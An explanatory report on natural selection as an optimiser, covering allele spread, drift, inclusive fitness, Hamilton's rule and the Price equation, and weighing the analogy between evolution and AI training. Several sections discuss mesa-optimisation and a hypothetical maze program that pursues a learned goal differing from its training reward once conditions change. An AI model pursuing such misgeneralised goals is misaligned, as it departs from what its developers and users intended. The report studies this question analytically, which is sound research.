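# Natural selection as an optimiser, and what its comparison with AI training can show

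## What is natural selection, and why is it compared with training an AI?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. Natural selection explains how an organ as intricate as the eye can arise without a designer. Researchers who study AI safety compare it with AI training. Engineers do not design the inner parts of a modern AI system either, but let an automatic procedure adjust a very large set of numbers until the system scores well at some task. Natural selection also built capable minds through a long series of small changes, yet people mostly do not aim at what selection rewarded, and some researchers read this as a warning about AI.

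### How an allele spreads

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so starve less often. They leave more pups, which tend to have long legs too, and over many generations long legs become common in the population. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals vary (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction).

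Heredity is the condition people most easily forget. A wolf that grows strong because it happens to find plenty of deer may raise many pups, but if they don't inherit its strength, the population won't change. Even when a trait is partly inherited, the population may not change. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring tend to be slightly shorter than their parents. These two effects can cancel, leaving the average height the same.

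Parents pass genes to their children. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops and works, and an allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene. Most mammals stop making lactase, the protein that breaks down milk sugar, after childhood, but some people carry an allele that keeps them making it. Biology LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* reports that geneticists find no trace of one such allele in Central European remains more than 5,000 years old, yet its frequency now exceeds 70% in many European populations. Adults who could live partly on milk evidently left more children. The same chapter explains why biologists track alleles rather than individuals. Every individual dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its particular combination of genes. Socrates may have descendants who carry some of his alleles, but nobody has his full set. Only the alleles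 last long enough to become steadily more or less common.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that each individual in a population carries one copy of a gene, as bacteria do, and passes an exact copy to its offspring. Out of 10,000 individuals, 1,000 carry allele A and 9,000 carry allele B. Carriers of B leave one offspring each on average, and carriers of A leave 1.01, an advantage of 1%. The next generation then holds 1,010 carriers of A and still 9,000 of B, so the share of A has risen from 10% to about 10.09%. The ratio of A to B grows by the same factor in every generation:

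ratio after *t* generations = starting ratio × (1.01)^*t*

| Generation | Share of allele A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00% |
| 1 | 10.09% |
| 2 | 10.18% |
| 3 | 10.27% |
| 10 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 23.1% |
| 221 | 50% |
| 442 | 90% |

The change would be too small to notice over three generations, but after a few hundred the allele has taken over. An allele that starts out rarer needs much longer. Barton (2016) plots one with the same 1% advantage that starts at one copy in 100,000 and takes roughly 1,150 generations to become common. For humans, at 25 years per generation, that is nearly 29,000 years.

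Humans and most other animals carry two copies of each gene and pass one of them, chosen at random, to each child. This makes the arithmetic longer, but selection still depends on how well an allele's carriers reproduce on average. The biologist George Williams wrote in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book on natural selection, that a gene "is selected on one basis only", which is its average effect on its own representation in future generations.

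The word for doing well in this contest is fitness, which in what follows means expected reproductive success relative to others in the population. "Expected" allows for luck. An animal with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, whichever way its life turns out. (Inclusive fitness is a broader measure that also takes in an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction.)

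The word "relative" matters just as much, because the calculation used only the ratio of 1.01 to 1. If all carriers of A and B had half as many offspring, A would spread in exactly the same way while the population dwindled towards extinction. Selection depends on how well the variants present in a population at a given time reproduce compared with each other, not on whether the population survives. Williams concluded that a species has no mechanisms that function for its own survival, although biologists had often written as if it did.

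### No foresight and no wants

Selection also cannot prepare for future conditions. Biology LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a virus related to HIV, which researchers began to treat with an antiviral drug twelve weeks later. The amount of virus in its blood fell at first. Then a mutation that made the virus resistant to the drug appeared and spread. It was undetectable in week 13 but present in every virus by week 20. The mutation could spread because the drug was already there. A month before treatment, it would have had no such advantage, and no process inside the macaque could have preserved it because a drug was coming. More generally, Godfrey-Smith argues that "local, short-term advantage" drives evolutionary change, through an accumulation of ordinary births, matings and deaths.

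Readers of Darwin complained from the start that the phrase "natural selection" suggested somebody doing the selecting. Darwin, in *Objections to the Theory of Descent with Modification Considered*, replied that he no more meant an "active power or Deity" than a writer who speaks of gravity ruling the planets. By "Nature" he meant only the combined result of many natural laws. The same caution applies to calling natural selection an optimiser. The word fairly describes the results, because over many generations selection produces eyes and wings that look as though somebody had searched through possible designs and kept those that worked. But selection has no mind or goals. When a biologist writes that it "favours" an allele, they mean that the allele's carriers tend to leave more offspring than other individuals do.

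### Drift and effective population size

The table above leaves out chance. In a real population, some carriers of a good allele die by accident, and each child receives only one of a parent's two copies. These chance events cause random changes in allele frequencies, called genetic drift. In the population of 10,000, drift typically moves the share of allele A up or down by about 0.3 percentage points per generation, while selection adds only 0.09. Selection still has the larger effect in the long run, because its small changes all go in the same direction while the random ones partly cancel. In a population of 50, drift would move the share by about four percentage points per generation, far more than the effect of the 1% advantage.

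The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. It is usually well below the actual number of individuals, because in most species some individuals never breed and the population has shrunk at times. *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017) gives the usual dividing line. Drift dominates if the effective population size multiplied by the allele's advantage is below one, and selection dominates if it is above one. For selection to dominate, a 1% advantage therefore needs an effective population of more than about 100, and an advantage of one part in 100,000 needs more than 100,000. Drift can therefore dominate the fate of a mutation in a rare animal even if selection would dominate for the same mutation in a fly.

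Even a new allele above the line is easily lost, because it begins as a single copy. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* examines the rule of thumb that an allele with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole of a large population. An allele with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance, so about 49 in 50 such improvements disappear soon after they arise.

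### Training a neural network

Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output. The calculation contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Instead of setting the parameters by hand, engineers choose a measure of how well the network performs and a procedure that changes the parameters to improve its performance. They call the measure a loss if it counts errors, so that lower is better, and a reward if it counts successes. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. A network that plays a game might receive a reward of one for a win and zero for a defeat, and training then makes the moves that led to wins more likely.

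The standard procedure is gradient descent, which can be shown with a network that has a single parameter. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a number *w*, and the right output for an input of 2 is 6. The best value of *w* is 3, but training starts from an arbitrary value, say 1. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low, and if the loss is the square of the error, it is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if *w* changed slightly. Here the slope is −16, so raising *w* a little lowers the loss. The procedure therefore raises *w* by a small multiple of the slope's size. With a multiple of 0.05, *w* goes to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3. In a real network, the procedure finds the slope for every parameter at once, adjusts them all slightly,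 and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

People often use a trained network in conditions that its training did not include. A distribution shift is a change between the conditions that shaped a system and those in which it acts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem this can cause with an imaginary program that learns to navigate mazes. The program receives a reward whenever it reaches a door, and all the doors in the training mazes are red. A program that heads for doors would earn the same reward in training as one that heads for red things, so the reward doesn't favour either. In mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the trained program may go to the doors, or it may steer with great skill to the red objects.

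The example separates two things that people often confuse when they talk about what an AI "is trained to do". The outer criterion is whatever selection or training rewards, which here is reaching a door. The learned goal is what the trained system in fact pursues. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer criterion the "base objective". They call the learned goal a "mesa-objective", but only in systems that internally search through possible actions or plans and pick those that score well by the system's own standard. They do not assume that every trained system does this, or even has a goal. A bottle cap, for example, is not trying to do anything, even though a person searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle.

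### The comparison

In evolution, the selection criterion was reproduction, and over hundreds of millions of years selection on it produced human brains, among other things. These brains search and plan, but seldom with the aim of spreading their owners' alleles. People use contraception, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as a process that optimised for one thing and produced minds that pursue others. Some researchers infer that an AI trained hard on one criterion will likewise end up with goals that differ from it, and that the difference will become apparent once the AI meets conditions unlike those of its training.

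The comparison is weaker evidence than it first sounds. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They define an optimiser as a system that searches for whatever scores well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Gradient descent fits this definition because programmers write the loss into the code. Natural selection fits less well, because a population of wolves contains no such formula, and "fitness" is a biologist's summary of which animals left offspring.

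Much of the argument over the comparison goes wrong because it treats three separate questions as one. The first is what selection favours. Population genetics answers this in terms of allele frequencies, and could do so fully even for a species of moss, which has no desires. The second is what organisms want, which depends on their brains and behaviour and is not settled by the genetics. Williams wrote that adaptations have "only one ultimate goal", the perpetuation of the genes responsible for them, but he meant their function, as when we say the goal of a lens is to focus light, and not anybody's motives. In the same chapter he remarks that an instinct for the sweetest fruit once led people to ripe and nutritious food and now leads many of them to eat more candy than fruit.

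Even a complete account of selection and human desires wouldn't be enough to draw conclusions about AI. That also requires the premise that gradient descent shapes a network's goals in much the way that selection shaped ours, which a person can reject while accepting everything about candy and contraception. Mistakes in the biology can also affect the conclusion about AI. Anyone who says that humans have drifted far from what evolution rewarded has to say what it rewarded. "Having many children" and "having many descendants a thousand years from now" are different criteria, and a small family that fails the first may still meet the second.

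## What is inclusive fitness, and does natural selection maximise it?

Most worker ants and honeybees never reproduce. They feed and defend the queen's young instead, and the alleles behind this behaviour have lasted for millions of years. If selection favoured only alleles that increase the number of offspring their carriers leave, alleles for giving up reproduction should have disappeared.

The British biologist William Hamilton saw that counting only an individual's own offspring leaves out the effect of helping other relatives. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, began with the familiar case of parental care. Parents that exhaust themselves feeding their young can still leave more copies of their alleles than parents that don't, because each child has an even chance of carrying any given allele of a parent's. A full brother or sister has the same chance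 of sharing an allele, so one that makes its carrier help siblings can spread too.

### Relatedness and the definition of inclusive fitness

Relatedness measures how much more likely another individual is than a random member of the population to carry one's alleles. Suppose that an allele makes up 10% of the copies of some gene, and that a woman inherited it from her mother. Her sister had a 50% chance of inheriting the same one of their mother's two copies. If she inherited the other, it still has a 10% chance of being this allele. Her maternal copy therefore has a 55% chance of being the allele, compared with 10% for a stranger's copy. That is halfway from 10% to certainty. The same holds for copies inherited from their father, so the relatedness of full sisters is one half. The DNA that all humans share, which is most of it, doesn't affect relatedness, because an allele that everybody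 carries cannot become more common.

For a first cousin to have inherited the same copy, the woman's copy must have come from the parent through whom the cousins are related, that parent's sibling must carry it too, and the sibling must have passed it on. Each step has a chance of one half, so the chance of all three is one eighth.

Inclusive fitness uses these fractions to credit individuals with their effects on relatives. Hamilton starts with the number of offspring an individual has and removes the effects of others' help or harm. He then adds the individual's effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. An extra child of the individual's own counts as one, and an extra child for a full sister counts as a half, because a niece is half as likely as a daughter to carry a given allele.

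People often forget to subtract the help received when they calculate inclusive fitness. Suppose two sisters could each raise two young alone. Each gives up one of her own so that the other can raise three more, and each ends up with four. The inclusive fitness of each is 2 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, which is higher than the 2 she would have had without any helping. Someone who added half the sister's total to her own would get 4 + ½ × 4 = 6. That figure counts the same help twice, once for the sister who received it and again for the one who gave it. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, point out that this "simple-weighted sum" is not inclusive fitness, and that in some models it wrongly predicts which alleles spread.

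Biologists can also count all the offspring an individual actually has, including those it owes to help from neighbours, and ask whether carriers of a helping allele have more on average because their neighbours tend to be carriers too. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, explain that this method, called neighbour-modulated fitness, generally gives the same answer. But it counts the effects of neighbours' help, which an animal can't change. Inclusive fitness covers only the effects of the animal's own behaviour, so it is the natural measure for asking how an animal would behave if it were trying to spread its alleles.

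### Hamilton's rule

The condition for an allele for helping to spread is

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring, and *r* is their relatedness. Suppose a bird's alarm call costs it 0.1 expected offspring, because the hawk may notice the caller, and gives the bird it warns 0.3. If the bird it warns is a full sibling, *rb* is 0.15. This exceeds 0.1, so selection favours calling. For a first cousin *rb* is only about 0.04, and selection opposes the call. The benefit to the cousin would have to exceed 0.8.

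| Recipient | Relatedness | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1 | more than 1 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | more than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | more than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | more than 8 |
| Stranger | 0 | no benefit is enough |

The rule also covers selfishness. In Hamilton's model, selection favours taking food from a sibling if the taker gains at least half as many offspring as the sibling loses. It favours taking anything even slightly useful from a stranger.

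A gene for helping relatives can spread without any animal calculating relatedness. In a 1955 passage that Birch reprints in *Kin Selection*, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of drowning themselves. If the child is their own or a sibling, five copies of the gene are saved for each one lost. For a nephew, two and a half are saved, and for a first cousin once removed, more copies are lost than saved. Haldane added that he had twice pulled people out of the water and had no time for such calculations. A gene for rescuing whoever is nearby can still spread if the people nearby are usually relatives.

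Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, suggested that the unusual genetics of ants, bees and wasps could help explain their sterile workers. Males in these species develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes, so all of a male's sperm are identical. Hamilton showed that full sisters therefore have a relatedness of three quarters, while a mother and daughter have the usual half. Other things being equal, a female would spread more copies of her alleles by raising a sister than by raising a daughter.

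The suggestion has weaknesses, some of which Hamilton quantified himself. Females are related to their brothers by only a quarter, so a worker who raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers gains no more than she would from raising her own young. If a queen mates equally with two males, the average relatedness among her daughters falls to one half. With eight males, his estimate for honeybees, it falls to about 0.31. Workers can still evolve at these values if the benefit of helping is large compared with the reproduction they give up, so high relatedness alone doesn't explain them.

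### The Price equation

Hamilton's argument concerns one kind of behaviour. George Price, an American chemist and journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found an equation for the effect of selection on any measurable trait:

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a parent's value for the trait, such as leg length. The parent's fitness *w* is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so the average of *w* is one. Δ*z* is the difference between the parent's value and the average value of its offspring. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if parents with high values of *z* tend to have high values of *w*. E is the average over all parents.

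The derivation, which follows Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, takes three steps. A parent with a fitness of 1.5 contributes one and a half times its share of the next generation, so the average trait among the offspring is the average of *w*(*z* + Δ*z*). Subtracting the parents' average gives

change = [average of *wz* − average of *z*] + average of *w*Δ*z*

Because the average of *w* is one, the part in square brackets equals the average of *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*, which is their covariance.

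In an imagined population of four wolves, two have legs 80 cm long and leave one pup each, and two have legs 90 cm long and leave three each. The average number of pups is two, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the covariance between fitness and leg length is 2.5 cm. If pups grow to their parent's leg length, the average leg length rises from 85 to 87.5 cm. If every pup's legs are 1 cm shorter than its parent's, the transmission term E(*w*Δ*z*) is −1 cm, and the average rises by only 1.5 cm. If they are 2.5 cm shorter, the average does not change, as in Godfrey-Smith's example of tall parents with slightly shorter children.

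The covariance term is the part of the change that is due to selection. It is positive for any heritable trait that goes along with having more offspring than others, whatever the reason. The transmission term covers everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, is emphatic that "everything" includes mutation, new food sources and lightning. (Frank has since extended the equation to learning algorithms.)

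Critics call the equation a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's advice that you win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that this is just what a child learning football needs to know. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict which wolves will have more pups. It also applies to only one generation at a time, so following a population for longer means supplying the fitnesses again for each generation. But it does define selection exactly, using only a trait and relative reproduction, without referring to a goal or an ideal wolf.

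Hamilton's rule follows from it in a few lines. Let *p* be 1 for carriers of an allele and 0 for everyone else, and let *p′* be the average of *p* among an individual's social partners. Now fit the best straight-line formula for fitness:

*w* = constant − *cp* + *bp′* + remainder

The fitting method leaves a remainder that has no covariance with *p*, so the covariance of *w* and *p* is −*c* Var(*p*) + *b* Cov(*p′*, *p*), where Var is the variance, a measure of how much *p* differs between individuals. Dividing by Var(*p*) gives *rb* − *c*, where *r* is Cov(*p′*, *p*)/Var(*p*). If nothing else changes the allele's frequency, the allele spreads exactly when *rb* exceeds *c*. In this version, relatedness means only that carriers tend to have carriers as partners, usually but not necessarily because of family ties.

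### Is anything maximised?

Many biologists go further and treat selection as maximising fitness. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch quotes a textbook on life histories whose analyses mostly assume that "natural selection maximizes some measure of fitness". The assumption matters for the comparison with AI because a process that always raised one quantity would look much more like training on a fixed reward.

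The best-known support for the claim that natural selection maximises fitness is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem, as stated in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020), is that selection's own contribution to the rate of change in mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This variance is the variation that comes from the separate average effects of individual alleles. "Mean fitness" must here refer to actual numbers of offspring, because average relative fitness is always one.

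The population of 10,000 from the start of this report illustrates the theorem. Carriers of allele A make up 10% of the population and leave 1.01 offspring on average, while the rest leave one. The variance in fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01², or nine millionths. In the next generation A makes up 10.09%, and the average number of offspring has risen by nine millionths. A variance can't be negative, so it seems that mean fitness can only go up.

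Fisher's theorem concerns only selection's own contribution to the change in mean fitness. Price (1972) showed this by splitting the change into one component for natural selection and another for changes in the environment. As A spreads, its carriers may eat the food that everyone depends on, and the average number of offspring can fall even though the selection component is positive. Fisher knew this and, as Grafen notes, added terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding, which later writers neglected.

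The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the popular image of populations climbing peaks in a landscape where height represents fitness. The chapter *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem* warns that populations climb only under particular conditions, and even then usually not by the steepest route. It concludes that likening selection to goal-directed choice is misleading.

Inclusive fitness might be a better candidate for what natural selection maximises, because it includes effects on relatives. Hamilton proved that, in his model, the population's average inclusive fitness always rises when individuals only give benefits to their neighbours. When they can also do harm, selection still moves the population in the direction of higher average inclusive fitness, but it may go too far and leave the average lower than before. His model assumes weak selection and random mating.

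The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen later tried to prove something closer to what field biologists assume. He showed that if every animal in a population takes whichever available action gives it the highest inclusive fitness, selection has no tendency to change allele frequencies. He also showed the converse. Birch and Okasha point out two limits. The result describes a population at equilibrium, but some populations never reach one because their allele frequencies keep cycling. It also assumes additivity, meaning that the effects of different individuals' actions on an animal's reproduction add up.

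The definition of inclusive fitness depends on crediting each effect to the individual who caused it. This requires the effects to be additive, and often they aren't. Suppose one hunter alone brings home enough meat to raise one extra child, while two hunting together bring home enough to raise four. Two of those four children result from cooperation, and there is no correct way to divide them between the hunters.

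This problem is central to a long and bad-tempered dispute. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and 137 biologists signed a reply accusing them of misunderstanding evolutionary theory. Birch and Okasha argue that the two sides were mostly talking about different rules. Nowak and his colleagues took *b* and *c* to be the fixed benefit and cost of an action, which makes the rule exact only when effects add up. Their opponents used the values of *b* and *c* that the straight-line formula above produces, so for them the rule is always true. But those values can change as the allele spreads, so an allele that satisfies the rule while it is rare may fail it later. Most researchers use a third version, an approximation that holds when selection is weak.

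Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, criticise the version of Hamilton's rule that is always true. In one example, they imagine a "jealous" animal that looks for successful neighbours and attacks them. The attacker loses its only offspring, and the victim has four offspring instead of five. Four is still well above average, so having a jealous partner is correlated with high reproduction. The straight-line formula therefore gives a positive *b* and a positive *c*, which would usually mean that the attacker is making a sacrifice to help. The correlation is real, but the attack reduces the victim's reproduction. Allen and colleagues conclude that evolution has no universal design principle.

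Levin and Grafen concede much of the mathematics and defend inclusive fitness as an approximation. They argue that many new alleles change behaviour only slightly. For example, an allele might make its carrier cooperate on one extra occasion in a hundred. Even if the carrier's partner is a close relative with the same allele, their extra acts will rarely fall on the same occasion, so the effects of acting together hardly matter and simple addition works well. They expect this to be normal in populations near equilibrium, and biologists usually find populations in that state. They also stress that inclusive fitness is practical, because a field biologist who watches which birds help and counts the chicks can estimate *b* and *c* without knowing any bird's genes, and the critics have no replacement that allows this.

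The defence is persuasive for its purpose, but it doesn't establish that selection maximises inclusive fitness in general. Levin and Grafen themselves say that field studies use maximisation as a working assumption to test ideas about behaviour, and usually can't test the assumption itself. Birch thinks it is more promising to look for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions, and then show that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

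### Selection without a single target

Some cases fall outside those conditions altogether. Each of an animal's two copies of a gene normally gets into half of its eggs or sperm, but certain alleles get into more than half. For example, male house mice with one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype pass it to around 90% of their offspring, but males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.

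Suppose a cheating allele in mice gets into 90% of its carriers' eggs and sperm but reduces their number of offspring by a fifth. An ordinary mouse with ten young passes a given gene copy to five of them on average. A carrier has only eight young but passes the cheating allele to about seven. The allele therefore spreads, although it helps neither its carriers nor their relatives. If one mouse in a hundred carries a single copy, the allele makes up 0.5% of the copies of that gene. The selection term of the Price equation, applied to whole mice, is about −0.1 percentage points, because carriers have fewer young. The transmission term is about +0.32 points, so the allele's share rises to about 0.72% in the next generation.

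Such alleles are uncommon enough that an animal's parts can work together. Levin and Grafen give the usual explanation, known as the "parliament of the genes". When such an allele leaves a mouse with fewer young, most of the mouse's other alleles are passed on less, so a mutation elsewhere in the genome that suppresses the allele can spread. What helps one of an animal's genes spread therefore usually helps the others, though not always.

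In other cases selection moves a population in a cycle. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote. While they are rare, they kill their neighbours and spread. Once nearly every cell has the antidote, the toxin kills almost nothing and wastes energy, so cells that make only the antidote take over. Once the toxin has gone, the antidote wastes energy too, and cells that make neither take over. Bacteria that make the toxin can then spread again. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a trait's success depends on how common it is. Each type in this cycle does better than the one it replaces, but the population ends up back where it started.

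Selection can also drive a population down. Take low bushes that leave 1.2 offspring each on average. A taller variant shades its neighbours and gains sunlight, but has to spend energy on a trunk. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is a common one:

| | Surrounded by short plants | Surrounded by tall plants |
|---|---|---|
| Short plant | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Tall plant | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A tall plant does better than a short one whatever its neighbours are like, so tallness spreads until every plant is tall. The population grew by 20% a generation when the plants were short, but it shrinks by 10% a generation once they are all tall. In reality the plants might thin out until they no longer shaded each other, but selection has no mechanism for returning the population to short plants.

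Average inclusive fitness rises throughout this decline, from 1.2 to 1.5, while the average number of offspring falls from 1.2 to 0.9. If the neighbours are unrelated, a tall plant's inclusive fitness includes neither the harm it does to them nor the harm it suffers from their shade. Even where selection does maximise inclusive fitness, the population can be heading for extinction.

### What the correction means for the comparison with AI

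Some writers on AI safety have used cases like these to criticise the comparison between evolution and training. In a common version of the comparison, evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness, but humans pursue other things. The critics reply that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not itself the target of selection. For example, a breeder who lets only pale moths breed is selecting for paleness. The allele for paleness would have high fitness, but that fitness measures how strictly the breeder selects, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness.

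Selection in the wild, on this view, is similar except that conditions keep changing. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until soot darkened the trees, then mostly dark, then mostly pale again as the air got cleaner. Selection favoured particular colours at particular times. It likewise favoured particular human desires, such as the desire for sex and the desire to care for children, and people still have them. An engineer can hold the criterion fixed throughout an AI's training, so the critics expect the AI to stay closer to its criterion than a comparison with humans and fitness suggests.

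The argument is right that human evolution had no written formula equivalent to a loss function, but it makes the changes in what selection favours look more arbitrary than they are. A breeder can choose any colour, and that colour will then have the highest fitness. In the wild, dark moths spread in sooty woods because birds overlooked them and they lived to breed. The favoured colour changed, but it succeeded for the same reason as before, so one could equally say that selection favoured matching the bark all along. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against itself, an early trick may stop working once its opponents have learned to answer it. Training then reinforces different moves, although the reward is still for winning.

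More importantly, the comparison with AI doesn't depend on selection maximising a single quantity. It depends only on the observation that a process which kept whatever led to reproduction produced minds with desires of their own, and that these desires can persist in conditions where they no longer lead to reproduction. This is true of selection as the Price equation describes it, including in the cases of cheating alleles and cycling bacteria. But the absence of a single maximised quantity does count against a bolder claim, that humans have departed almost completely from the one goal evolution set them and that AIs will depart as far from theirs. Evolution set no such goal, so nobody can measure how far humans have departed from it.

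## How many generations ahead can natural selection act?

Natural selection can act on an allele's effects for only a limited number of generations, while those effects stay strongly enough correlated with the allele's own spread. This number of generations is called the selection horizon. For example, a couple who raise two well-fed children may have more descendants in a thousand years than a couple who raise six hungry ones, but whether selection can favour the smaller family depends on how soon the difference begins to show.

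Some alleles help their carriers in every generation. The allele for digesting milk helped the people who carried it, then the children and grandchildren who inherited it. Selection acts on such an allele in each generation, so its spread never depends on a benefit that comes generations later.

A hypothetical allele leads people to plant trees that bear no nuts for two centuries. The planter does the work, but only people in about the eighth generation eat the nuts. Selection can favour planting only if those people are more likely than others to carry the allele. This holds even if carriers plant new trees in every generation, because each tree takes its planter's work and feeds only people born much later.

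### Halving with each generation

Relatedness halves with each generation of descendants. It is one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild and 1/2^*k* for a given descendant *k* generations later. Hamilton's rule then becomes

*b* / 2^*k* > *c*

where *c* is the number of children that the act costs the planter, and *b* is the total number of extra children that it gives to her descendants in generation *k*. If planting costs her one child, it must give her grandchildren more than four extra children between them, or her descendants in the tenth generation more than 1,024. A thousand years is about 40 generations, and the figure for the fortieth is over a trillion.

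Drift sets a limit even when the act costs nothing. Suppose that one person receives a benefit that raises their reproduction by 1%. The gain to the planter's allele depends on how far down the family that person is:

| Who benefits | Chance of carrying the planter's allele | Advantage to the allele |
|---|---|---|
| The planter | 1 | 1% |
| A child | 1/2 | 0.5% |
| A grandchild | 1/4 | 0.25% |
| A descendant in generation 4 | 1/16 | 0.06% |
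| A descendant in generation 7 | 1/128 | 0.008% |
| A descendant in generation 8 | 1/256 | 0.004% |

In an effective population of 10,000, drift swamps any advantage below about 1/(2*N*ₑ), where *N*ₑ is the effective population size. That is 0.005%, so the benefit disappears from selection's reach at about the eighth generation. The threshold is only a rough one, and Casillas and Barbadilla's dividing line of 1/*N*ₑ would bring the limit forward by a generation. Setting the halved advantage equal to the threshold gives

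horizon ≈ log₂(2 × *N*ₑ × advantage)

or log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 generations in this example. The logarithm makes the horizon hard to extend. An effective population a thousand times larger adds only ten generations, and a benefit ten times larger adds just over three.

The halving results from sex between unrelated partners. An animal that reproduces without sex passes its whole genome to every descendant, apart from new mutations, so helping a distant descendant benefits its genes almost as much as helping a daughter. *The evolution of intergenerational discounting in offspring quality* (2005) tests the consequences by modelling how much parents invest in each of their young. Selection favoured lower investment when reproduction was sexual, and also when mutation was frequent. When the number of surviving young conflicts with the number of distant descendants, biologists who study life histories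 usually predict the outcome of selection from the number of distant descendants. But the models show that many of those descendants no longer have the trait that provided for them.

### Benefits that reach every descendant

A grove can feed only a limited number of the planter's descendants, but some benefits don't shrink as more people share them. Suppose an ancestor discovers how to make a poisonous root edible, every child in her family learns the method from a parent, and it raises each descendant's reproduction by 1%. In a population of constant size, people have two children on average, so the number of her descendants roughly doubles with each generation, while each descendant's chance of carrying a given allele of hers halves. In the fifth generation she has about 32 descendants, each with a 1/32 chance, so on average one of them carries the allele. The allele therefore gains as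 much in that generation as it would if she alone had received the 1% increase.

This lasts only while her descendants are a small part of the population. A person is outside the family only if both parents are. If people mate at random and a fraction *f* of one generation descends from her, the fraction in the next generation is 1 − (1 − *f*)². Starting from one person in 10,000, her descendants make up about 10% of the population after ten generations, 56% after 13 and 96% after 15. In a population of *N* people, they become a majority after roughly log₂ *N* generations, which is about 13 for 10,000 people and 20 for a million. The allele's advantage shrinks in proportion to the share of people still outside the family, and once everybody can prepare the root, knowing how gives nobody an advantage over anyone else. If neighbours copy the recipe, the advantage ends sooner.

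Changing conditions shorten the horizon further. The trees may die in a drought, or the family may move away from where the root grows. If each generation brings a 10% chance of a change that makes the original act useless, the act's expected value falls to 43% after eight generations, before any halving. If later conditions are as likely to make the act harmful as helpful, its expected value is zero. Change is less of a problem for alleles that act afresh in every generation, because selection can start to disfavour them when they stop working, as it did with dark moths when the air got cleaner.

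In a well-mixed population, selection could not favour a trait just because it would lead to many descendants in a thousand years. Alleles for raising fewer, better-fed children can spread, but only if those children go on to have more children themselves. In comparisons with AI training, "what evolution rewarded" should therefore mean reproduction over the next few generations.

### The sex ratio

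The roughly equal numbers of boys and girls are good evidence that selection reaches at least the second generation. A population would usually grow faster with fewer males, because one male can father the young of many females. *Evolving to Extinction*, on Read the Sequences, compares two imaginary groups in which every mother has four children. Mothers have two sons and two daughters in one group, and one son and three daughters in the other. The group with more daughters has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren.

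Selection nevertheless pushes that group back towards equal numbers, for a reason that Ronald Fisher made famous in 1930. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. With three daughters to every son, each daughter has four children and each son has twelve. An ordinary mother, with three daughters and one son, has 24 grandchildren, half of them through her son. A mother with four sons has 48. She has no more children than the ordinary mother, so her advantage appears only in the number of grandchildren. Alleles for having sons spread until sons are no longer the rarer sex, and if daughters become rarer, alleles for having daughters spread in the same way.

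Fisher's argument predicts that parents will put equal total resources into sons and daughters. If raising a son took half the resources of raising a daughter, selection would lead to two sons for every daughter. The argument also assumes that males compete for mates throughout the population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers and sisters hatch in the same place and mate there, so extra sons would mostly compete with each other. Hamilton showed in 1967 that selection then favours mothers who produce mainly daughters.

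### Ageing and grandmothers

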